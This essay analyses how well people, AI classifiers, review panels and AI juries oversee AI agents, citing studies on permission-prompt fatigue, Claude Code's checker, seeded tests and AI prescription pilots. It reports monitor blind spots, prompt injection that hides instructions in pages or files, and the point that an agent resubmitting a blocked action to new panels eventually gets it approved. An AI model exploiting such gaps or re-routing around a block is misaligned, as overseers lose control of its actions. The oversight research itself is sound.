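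Many users also avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About 62% of users had used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve certain shell commands automatically, and many of those rules let any program in a language such as Python run.

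In an earlier Anthropic analysis, which The Decoder summarises in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. An interruption can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it usually comes too late to stop a deletion that takes a second. Some of the increase in automatic approval may also be because people who distrusted the agent gave up on it early.

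None of these figures is a miss rate. If a share b of requests is harmful, m is the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then

approval rate = (1 − b)(1 − f) + bm

A reviewer who catches every harmful request and one who misses them all can both approve 93% of requests. If 1% of requests are harmful, this happens when the first reviewer also refuses 6.1% of the harmless requests and the second refuses 7.1% of them. A 93% approval rate proves that harmful requests got through only if more than 7% of requests were harmful, because only 7% were refused. The true share is probably far lower, since most of an agent's commands are routine.

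Refusals are hard to interpret too. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, and only 34% when it was about to run a risky command. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission requests. This shows that people read some of what they approve. But a plan offers more to disagree with, so we can't attribute the gap to attention alone.

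The same ambiguity affects a study of agent-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think habit is the more likely explanation because people were commenting less. But better code would also attract fewer comments, and they acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the code had improved.

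Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference. It could therefore be risky for software to treat past approvals as permission for future actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or refuse proposals. It also recommends testing whether they notice materially wrong proposals, which is the only one of these methods that measures how often reviewers miss such errors.

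### Asking people to approve something harmful

A study commissioned by Anthropic measured how often people refuse a dangerous command from an AI agent. Each of its 1,053 paid testers saw one such command in a test environment, where it could not actually run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

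The checker blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the checker had allowed. If either could have stopped a command, they would have caught 943 out of 1,053, or 89.6%, barely more than the checker alone.

Anthropic was reporting on its own product and arguing for a change it had already decided to make. The testers also had less at stake than developers working on their own projects, and some may reasonably have assumed that commands in a test environment couldn't do much damage. Anthropic did not report how often the testers or the checker refused harmless commands in this study. The 86% miss rate is good evidence that people under these conditions were not reading the prompts, but it may overstate how often developers would approve a harmful command on a company's live database.

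Anthropic also compared the checker with developers' manual approval in real work. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to share their data. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the checker. Users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

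Yan's experiment had no commercial interest behind it and recorded both wrongly approved and wrongly blocked actions. It gave 113 people a simulated day with an AI assistant that proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of these extras and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. Some of the extras they allowed may not have been mistakes, since users may accept help they didn't request. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

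Participants in a second group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The share of extras they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the first group. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and then approved two thirds of the extras they were asked about. Yan recruited part of this group separately, which makes the comparison less reliable, but it does not support the idea that people protect themselves better by setting rules while calm and unhurried.

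### Handing routine approvals to a checker

Claude Code's checker reviews only some actions. The agent can read and search files without approval, and can edit files inside the project folder, where developers can inspect the changes later. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that compares the action with what the user asked for and with more than twenty kinds of prohibited behaviour. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions start in this mode on every plan.

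The case for the change rests on how people actually behave. A checker that catches anything is an improvement for the quarter of sessions that would otherwise start with no checks. In Anthropic's study, the catch rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Every user also gets the same checker at every hour, so developers no longer have to worry about two of the worst cases, the least careful person and the most tired one.

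A good checker could also make the remaining human decisions easier. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the checker flags 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, the rates Anthropic first published. About one flagged action in six would then be dangerous. The research on rare targets suggests that a person who reviewed only flagged actions would miss far fewer dangerous ones than someone who reviewed every action.

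Yan's third group partly tests that prediction. An AI model approved 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 extras, so extras made up 70% of their prompts, up from 39% without filtering. Participants blocked 53.9% of the extras, slightly less than the people who reviewed every action themselves, although the difference could easily be chance. Filtering produced no visible benefit, but ten prompts may be too few for habits to form. Some participants may have assumed that the model had already removed anything serious.

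The main argument against the checker is that it misses some dangerous actions. Anthropic's early estimate of a 17% miss rate came from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some work as permission for a much more destructive step. Anthropic called the checker "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

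An independent test produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks with clear goals but deliberately vague limits. The system let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because they were edits inside the project folder. Among the 160 actions it did assess, the classifier let through 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. It therefore blocked permitted actions slightly more often than forbidden ones, so on these tasks it could not tell them apart.

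These tasks were much harder than ordinary work, and nobody has measured how people would do on them. The test also took place in April, before Anthropic strengthened the checker with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. On Apollo's artificial attacks, that work cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic reports a test of the checker against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of an agent. With the checker on, no attack succeeded against the three newest Claude models across 72 scenarios, each tried ten times. But attacks on the latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without the checker, so the test shows very little about what the checker adds. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, which the company that ran it had developed against an older model.

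Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely about AI tools, raised a more basic objection in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). He doubted any defence against prompt injection that relies on AI, because such a system may not give the same answer every time. He noted that the default rules let the agent install the outside software a project lists, which could be compromised. In August, Willison accepted that the checker was better than asking people to approve every few steps. But he pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

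Using one checker for everyone removes the variation between people and from hour to hour, but it also leaves a company more exposed to the small share of requests that the checker gets wrong. If a thousand developers review the same harmful command, some will probably refuse it, and one of them may warn the others. A single checker with a blind spot for that command may approve it for all of them.

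Willison would rather run agents in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and network connections they can use. Those restrictions would still apply if the checker and the user both approved something they shouldn't.

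## Second reviewers and juries

A second reviewer can catch some of the first one's mistakes, but people who check the same thing tend to miss the same things. If two reviewers each missed 1% of bad items and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only one bad item in 10,000. When their misses overlap, they miss more than that together. Engineers who estimate accident risks at nuclear plants have allowed for this overlap since the 1970s.

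### What a second check is worth

Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1983) gives the standard formulas for the chance that a second person fails when the first has already failed. N is the second person's miss rate when working independently, and the last two columns assume an N of 1% for both people.

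| Level of dependence | Formula | Second person's miss rate after the first has missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

With moderate dependence, the pair misses 15 times as many bad items as the simple multiplication predicts. However good the two reviewers are, the second misses more than one in seven of the items the first missed, so adding the second cuts misses by a factor of seven at most. Dependence matters much less when reviewers are bad. Two reviewers with the 86% miss rate of Anthropic's paid testers would together miss 74% of dangerous commands if they were independent and 76% if they were moderately dependent, so the second is of little use either way.

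The levels themselves are rough guesses. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) notes that Swain and Guttmann documented no technical basis for them and recommended revising them as data came in, yet analysts have used them unchanged for four decades. Yang and Park rewrite all five formulas as d + (1 − d)N, where d runs from 0 to 1, and estimate d from students' errors in starting up a simulated reactor. Their example estimates range from 20% to 100%, all above the moderate level of 14%. But each estimate is based on only one or two double failures, and the same student made both errors in each, so the errors were probably more dependent than those of two people would be.

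When two reviewers have the same miss rate, d is also the correlation between their misses, so data on raters can be used to estimate d too. The human labels Kohli analysed had correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16, which is between low and moderate dependence or slightly above. Kohli's figures for nine AI judges imply correlations of 0.33 to 0.39.

Reviewers' errors can be dependent even if the reviewers never meet. Suppose two reviewers catch every bad item in nine tenths of their work but each miss 10% of the bad items in the remaining, harder tenth. If bad items are spread evenly, each reviewer misses 1% overall, so we might hope that both would miss only 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. In fact both miss 10% × 10% of the bad items in the harder tenth, which is 0.1% overall and ten times the hoped-for rate. Reviewers who work in the same way are also more likely to make the same mistakes. Swain and Guttmann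 give the example of someone who checks a sum by adding up the column again. Adding from the top both times is likely to repeat a mistake, while adding from the bottom the second time is more likely to reveal it.

### Whether a partner makes people check less

People may also put in less effort when they know that someone else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, found that two-person crews on a simulated flying task were just as likely as individuals to miss events that a computer aid had failed to announce and to follow its wrong advice.

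According to Skitka's *Automation*, an earlier report for NASA, the experiment had 48 pairs and 48 individuals, each with six chances to make each kind of error. On average they missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong recommendations, and having a partner made no detectable difference to either. Two independent observers who each miss 31% of events would both miss only about 10%. A study of this size would probably have detected an improvement that large but could have overlooked a smaller one. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on and could not press the response buttons themselves, so they were weaker backups than a second reviewer with a vote.

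Later experiments measured how closely each person monitored the system. Domeinski and colleagues ran one in 2007 with a simulated chemical plant. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, reports that participants who believed a partner was monitoring the same automated process checked it less often and ran a higher risk of missing its failures. The 2007 study did not compare the combined performance of two partners with that of one person.

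Cymek and colleagues made that comparison with 36 participants, who could check up to 144 automated decisions in 48 minutes. People working alone fully checked 112 on average, while those with a partner checked 85 each. Between them, the two partners covered 125, but the difference between 125 and 112 could be due to chance. If both partners had worked as hard as people working alone and chosen what to check independently, they would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore eliminated about half of the possible gain. The pairs' advantage shrank after the first eight minutes or so, as people working alone began checking more.

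Partners loaf less when they expect someone to look at their individual results. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) found that people checked more if they knew they would receive individual feedback. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), partners who expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, so the pairs did no better than individuals. Partners who expected individual feedback did about as well as people working alone, and the pairs then found more failures. A company with two reviewers could apply this at little expense by scoring each one separately.

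### Keeping the second check independent

Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer may also help. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched 320 images resembling mammograms for a letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair and could not see each other's marks. People working alone found 40% of the targets. The pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent people who each find 40%. They also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per pair compared with 1.6 for someone working alone. The partners were never connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards, so the experiment shows that merely believing in a partner did not reduce effort on this task.

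In a second experiment, the second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks. They spent less time searching but found about as many targets as the first inspectors, with fewer false alarms, and pairs still found more targets than individuals did. Showing the first verdict is riskier when the first reviewer seems dependable. Cymek describes a proofreading study in which people who worked after a highly reliable checker spent less time and missed more errors, while people who worked after a less reliable one did not. Someone who reviews an agent's action after an AI checker has approved it may face a similar risk.

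Independence is hard to maintain in everyday work. In one hospital study, observers watched nurses give 3,563 doses that required a double check. Only 1% of those doses were checked independently. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

Independent checks also help some people more than others. In simulated wards, experienced nurses caught 83% of medication errors with an independent double check and 63% with a single check. Nurses with less than five years' experience, who are the most likely to need a second check, gained no detectable benefit from it. They caught 67% with a double check and 73% with a single check, a difference that could be chance. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison on real wards, which found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking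 and 2.98 with single-checking. That 29% reduction is far less than two independent checks should achieve.

*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies outside healthcare and concluded that two people did not outperform one in any of them. The results with individual feedback and hidden verdicts suggest that this conclusion is too sweeping, but it is still a fair warning against adding a second reviewer and changing nothing else.

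### How many approvals to require

Some reviewers fail completely, approving or blocking everything. A voting rule can guarantee the right outcome if there are few enough such reviewers, even when nobody knows who they are.

Suppose a panel has n reviewers, of whom up to f may fail in either way, and the others are always right. An action goes ahead if at least k reviewers approve it.

- To stop every bad action, k must be greater than f, because all f failed reviewers might approve it. The smallest safe value is f + 1.
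- To let every good action through, the n − f working reviewers must be able to supply all k approvals, because the failed ones might all block it. So n − f must be at least f + 1, which means that n must be at least 2f + 1.

The rule is therefore to require f + 1 approvals from at least 2f + 1 reviewers. With exactly 2f + 1 reviewers, this is a simple majority. Requiring two approvals from three reviewers tolerates one failure, and requiring three from five tolerates two. No rule can work with only 2f reviewers, because if half approve and half object, the votes don't show which half failed.

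A company that knows which failure is more common can use a smaller panel. By the same reasoning, if up to a reviewers may approve everything and up to b may block everything, the company needs a + 1 approvals from a panel of a + b + 1 reviewers. The evidence on permission prompts suggests that approving everything is the more common failure. To protect against two reviewers who approve everything and one who blocks everything, the company needs three approvals from four reviewers. If two reviewers might fail in either way, it needs three approvals from five.

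The guarantee holds only if no panel has more than f weak reviewers. If a tenth of a large workforce approves everything and the company picks panels at random, a three-person panel will include at least two of these reviewers 2.8% of the time, and a five-person panel will include at least three 0.9% of the time. A company that knows who its weak reviewers are could avoid this by never putting two of them on the same panel.

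### When the other reviewers make mistakes too

A wrong verdict on an item does the same damage whether the reviewer made an honest mistake or has failed completely. The rule therefore gives the right outcome whenever no more than f verdicts on an item are wrong. To tolerate one failed reviewer and a mistake by another on the same item, a company needs approval from three of five reviewers.

The table shows what happens when each working reviewer independently misses 10% of bad actions and wrongly blocks 5% of good ones. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the false alarm rate.

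| Approvals required | All reviewers work | One approves everything | One blocks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 10% / 5% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| Two of three | 2.8% / 0.7% | 19% / 0.3% | 1% / 9.8% |
| Three of five | 0.9% / 0.1% | 5.2% / under 0.1% | 0.4% / 1.4% |
| Three of three | 0.1% / 14.3% | 1% / 9.8% | 0% / 100% |

When one reviewer approves everything, the two-of-three panel misses 19% of bad actions, nearly twice as many as a single working reviewer, because a mistake by either of the other two lets a bad action through. The panel no longer guarantees zero misses, and its miss rate is about 2m, where m is the miss rate of each working reviewer.

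Requiring all three approvals gives every reviewer a veto. A bad action then gets through only if everyone misses it, so the panel misses 1% of bad actions even when one member approves everything. But one member who blocks everything stops all the work, and ordinary false alarms from all three reviewers add up.

Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 are bad and all three reviewers work. On average, the two-of-three rule lets through 0.28 bad actions and wrongly blocks about 72 good ones, while the veto lets through 0.01 and blocks about 1,425. The veto therefore blocks about 5,000 more good actions for each additional bad one it stops. That could be worthwhile for commands that might erase a customer database, but hardly for routine edits, where the delays would give people a reason to remove the veto. A refusal also has to be final, because an agent that can resubmit the same action to new panels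 will eventually find one that approves it.

Dependence between reviewers also weakens a veto. If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad actions, both miss the same action 1% of the time when their errors are independent, but 2.3% of the time when their errors are moderately dependent.

### Juries that vote on a debate

A judge who must choose between two answers can't veto one without accepting the other. A jury has to combine its members' verdicts by voting or discussion. Carro and colleagues tested both methods in an October 2026 study of 507 people.

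The study used ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). It included 100 pairs of statements, and each pair had one true statement and one false one. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to believe that US policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, not an existing market.

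Each participant chose a statement, read a debate or consultancy session argued by Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Unlike in the story-reading experiments, the debaters had no hidden text to quote from.

| Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
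| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three gains from debate were statistically significant, and the small drop in consultancy was not. But the debate judges started ten points behind the consultancy judges, so their gain looks more impressive than their final accuracy. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges were right after the debate, with a margin of error of about ten points, which is wide enough to include chance performance.

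The benefit of voting is smaller than the table suggests. Carro and colleagues formed the juries by regrouping people who had judged debates in two of the experiments, rather than recruiting new ones. Individually, these people were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so a majority vote added about one percentage point and a vote weighted by confidence added about four. If every judge had a 61.3% chance of being right on every question, a majority vote of three independent judges would be right 67% of the time. The percentages imply 72 juries, which is too few to distinguish the majority vote's 62.5% from 67%, and the weighted vote was right in only two more juries than the majority vote.

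Weighting by confidence works only if confident people are more often right. They were in this study, where judges who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. But in the detective-story debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. A developer would need to check which pattern holds for its own judges before giving confident ones more weight.

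Group discussion after a debate did not detectably improve accuracy. Small groups talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and individual accuracy went from 63.0% after the debate to 62.2% after the discussion. When people instead discussed the question with two AI models, each assigned to one of the statements, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this could be due to chance.

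### AI juries and the pull of the majority

Debate was less dependable with AI judges. When they judged without any assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance.

The researchers built AI juries by telling some judges to hold the true general belief and others the false one, but let them change their minds if the debate gave good reasons. Each debate went to two juries, one with a narrow majority assigned the true belief and the other with a narrow majority assigned the false one. Juries that followed their majority's assigned belief would therefore be right about half the time.

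Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did little better. The accuracy of their majority vote rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, but neither that gain nor the gain from weighted voting was significant. Juries of seven were not significantly more accurate than juries of three.

During discussion, the copies moved towards the majority view, whether it was right or wrong. In three-member juries, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the jury had to reach a consensus, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%.

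Minority judges who held the correct belief gave it up in 25.8% of cases, while those who held the false belief corrected it in only 17.7%, even though the correct judges had reported more confidence. Requiring consensus also lowered the juries' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of that loss came from juries whose majority held the correct belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. The majority's influence can't explain that fall, so a lone mistaken judge must sometimes have won over the others.

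Mixed juries, whose seven judges came from several AI models and had different personas, did better after discussion, with accuracy rising from 58.3% to 64.3%. In juries made up of copies of one model, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be chance. In the mixed juries, mistaken minority judges corrected themselves more often than correct ones gave in (27.8% against 11.1%). Carro and colleagues changed the models and the personas together, so they can't say which helped. They also did not test whether mixed juries that only vote do better than uniform ones. The judges may have been following conflicting instructions instead of changing their minds, so all of these results are a weak guide to how AI judges with beliefs of their own would behave.

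### Questions that most jurors get wrong

Average accuracy can also hide that a jury does better than a single judge on questions most judges get right, and worse on questions most get wrong. On the easiest detective story, which 72% of judges got right, a majority of three independent judges would be right 81% of the time. On the hardest, which 29% got right, the majority would be right 20% of the time. With a jury of seven, the figures would be 90% and 11%. The average over the two stories stays near 50% whatever the size of the jury.

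A jury therefore helps only on questions where its typical member does better than chance, and overseers can't tell from the votes which questions those are. Three judges would be unanimous 40% of the time on the easiest story and 38% of the time on the hardest, but on the hardest their unanimous choice would nearly always be an innocent suspect.

Unlike a jury, a group of reviewers can let any one member veto a command. Suppose seven reviewers independently judge a dangerous command so deceptive that each has only a 29% chance of noticing the danger. A majority vote would stop the command 11% of the time, while a single-veto rule would stop it 91% of the time. With the 5% false alarm rate used above, the veto rule would also block 30% of harmless commands.

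## Testing overseers and helping the weakest

A voting rule protects a panel only if few enough of its members have failed, and the votes alone can't show how many have. A company can find out with seeded tests, which mix items with known answers into the reviewers' normal work. Airports have used such tests for more than 20 years, and their records show how much testing it takes to assess one person.

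### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Threat image projection software tests airport security screeners by occasionally adding a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

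The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images, showing each threat from four angles, and replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. The software's target was to add one of these images, at a random position, to 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button and immediately learned whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener had to examine the bag again without the added image, since the real contents might still include a weapon. If it wasn't, staff inspected the bag further. Screeners knew about the tests but not which bags had fictional threats.

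The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and they often have to pass a recertification before returning to screening. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

Seeded tests might improve detection as well as measure it, because they make threats less rare and give people feedback. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues' experiment with planted targets supports this. But the benefit may be modest at the rates airports use. Interpolating between the results of Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's experiment suggests that raising the share of images with a target from 1% to 3% would cut the miss rate only from 30% to about 23%. Screeners' scores at the European airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had just seen the same images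 many times.

Screeners who scored higher on the fictional threats were also better at finding real prohibited items. The airport ran covert tests in which auditors tried to get such items past the screeners, who found 79% of them. A score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real ones, so someone who catches 90% of the fictional threats probably catches fewer than 90% of the real ones.

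### Seeded items that look different

One reason for the gap is that some of the images look artificial. A projected bomb may lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, or seem to pass through the heel of a shoe. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 83 professional screeners 600 of an airport's images, with and without the projected threat. Odd angles, which affected about one image in six, made threats easier to find, but seeming to pass through other objects had no detectable effect. The researchers estimated that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

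That is a small error, and airports can reduce it by projecting threats into fuller bags, where the flaws are less common. The tests are also limited to threats that someone has thought of, so a new kind of bomb would not be in the library. Buser and colleagues also mention a side effect of instant feedback. Screeners who only encounter fictional threats may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the software shows that it added nothing.

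Companies that label data use the same method, often called "gold questions". A project manager chooses questions whose answers experts agree on, mixes them into each worker's queue, and retrains or blocks workers who get too many wrong. This catches people who click at random. It is less useful for subtle judgements, because questions that all the experts agree on are usually easier than the rest. In preference training, a rater's score on undisputed comparisons is weak evidence of how they handle disputed ones. Workers may also recognise questions that appear repeatedly, and a worker who passes everything to a chatbot may get a perfect score.

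The mismatch can grow during training. In the earlier example of selection among errors, the miss rate rose from 17% to 79% in three rounds. A developer who built a seeded test from the original errors and never changed it would measure 17% every time. The developer needs to keep adding mistakes from the current model, including ones found only after an overseer had approved them. Even then, the test will lack the mistakes that nobody has found. Having another AI system create errors for the test, as Bowkis and colleagues propose for research papers, would add some that people wouldn't think of.

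A realistic test using an AI agent's permission prompts might alter a command the agent was about to run, for example by making it delete the folder above the intended one. A dangerous command unrelated to the task would stand out, like a bomb at an odd angle. The software would have to block the altered command whatever the reviewer clicked, then show the original for a new decision. It should also count false alarms, in which the reviewer refuses a harmless request, because the airport's scores recorded only hits and misses.

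The results are more useful when the developer reports them separately for each kind of error. If reviewers catch 90% of destructive commands but only 20% of data leaks, their combined score depends mostly on how many of each the test contains. If an attacker or further training shifts the agent towards data leaks, the damage depends on the 20% catch rate.

### How many tests one person needs

A reviewer who misses a share p of bad items will catch all n planted as tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the reviewer does catch all n, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this result less than 5% likely. This puts an upper limit on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thirty tests without a miss therefore give a limit of about 10%, and 300 give about 1%.

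A claim about the weakest of 20 reviewers needs more evidence, because it has to hold for all of them. Suppose all 20 miss 10% of bad items. Each has less than a 5% chance of passing 29 tests without a miss, but there is a 62% chance that at least one will. To keep the overall risk of a false reassurance at 5%, the company can limit the risk to 0.25% per reviewer.

| Miss rate to rule out | Clean tests for one reviewer | Clean tests for each of 20 reviewers |
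|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 57 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 117 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 597 |

Measuring the reviewers' average miss rate takes far fewer tests than measuring each reviewer's. If the 20 reviewers take 15 tests each and miss nothing, those 300 results show that their average miss rate is below 1%. With the same allowance for testing 20 people, the same results show only that each reviewer's miss rate is below 33%.

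The table assumes perfect records, which even good reviewers may not achieve. Someone who misses 1% of bad items has only a 56% chance of catching all 57. A more forgiving rule is to give each reviewer 98 tests and allow up to two misses. This supports the same claim that nobody misses 10% or more, and a reviewer who misses 1% passes 92% of the time. The company has to choose the rule before it sees the results, or it could keep testing people until they pass.

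At the airport's rate of roughly three seeded items per hundred, a reviewer who handles 100 permission prompts a day would take 19 working days to complete 57 tests and 199 to complete 597. A limit of 10% is therefore practical for ordinary teams, but a limit of 1% takes most of a working year, and the reviewer's performance may change in that time. The company could seed more items, but this would interrupt people more often.

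These limits also apply only to the conditions under which people took the tests. Fifty-seven clean results from Monday mornings don't show how a reviewer performs at the end of a night shift. To make a claim about the worst hour or the worst kind of error, the company needs enough tests from that hour or with that kind of error.

### One hundred acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments for adults. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the next 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and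 it does not treat severe acne.

If the physician finds nothing wrong in the first 100 cases, the 95% upper limit on the system's error rate is about 3%. A clean record would be surprising, though. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. If they disagree with 4%, the chance of no disagreements in 100 cases is under 2%. Four disagreements in 100 cases would put the upper limit at about 9%.

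A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, because there may be two sound treatments. An earlier pilot lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions, and the company graded disagreements by medical risk. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the cases reported after about three months ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and a clinician was still authorising every request. Outside testers had also found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, which a sample of ordinary patients might never reveal.

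The larger uncertainty is whether the physician notices the system's errors. If the system errs at a rate e and the physician catches a share c of those errors, the review reveals errors at a rate of e × c. A clean record in 100 cases limits that product to 3%, so the limit on e is 3% for a physician who catches every error, 6% for one who catches half and 15% for one who catches a fifth. A physician who approved everything would also produce a clean record, but that record would place no limit on e.

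The evidence from permission prompts and mammograms gives reason to worry about this, since the physician sees recommendations that are nearly always acceptable. Seeded tests would help with this too. If a physician caught all 29 wrong recommendations in a test, we could be 95% confident that c was above 90%, and the upper limit on the system's error rate would rise only from 3% to 3.3%. (We could be at least 90% confident in the combined claim, because either part could be wrong.) If several physicians share the 100 cases, each physician needs testing.

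Larger samples reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. If the next 500 reviews were also clean, the limit would fall to 0.5%. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives larger numbers for Doctronic, with 250 patients reviewed in real time and 1,000 afterwards. Clean results would lower the limit to 1.2% and then 0.24%. But a physician who overlooks a particular kind of error will overlook it just as often in 1,250 cases. Nolla's chief medical adviser told the local broadcaster KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases in advance. The value of that evidence also depends on how the company decided which recommendations were right.

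### AI critics and fact-checkers

Seeded tests can identify weak overseers, but the company then has to help or replace them. One kind of help is an AI system that points out possible mistakes. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI described an early example, CriticGPT, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They had contractors insert bugs into AI-written programs and describe them as a code reviewer would, then used these examples to train a model to write critiques. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, but contractors who worked with it made fewer false reports than the model did alone and caught about as many bugs.

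Google DeepMind tried a similar approach with factual claims. In *Scalable Oversight*, a July 2024 talk, Bridgers described an AI assistant that searched the web and wrote a report for raters who were checking a model's answers. Bridgers explained that an overall gain in accuracy can hide a serious problem. Raters improved when the assistant was right, though not to 100%, but did worse than they would have done alone when it was wrong.

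A simple model shows who gains from such help. Suppose a rater is right with probability h when working alone and adopts the assistant's answer with probability r, whether or not it is correct. With an assistant that is right with probability a, the rater's accuracy becomes

ra + (1 − r)h

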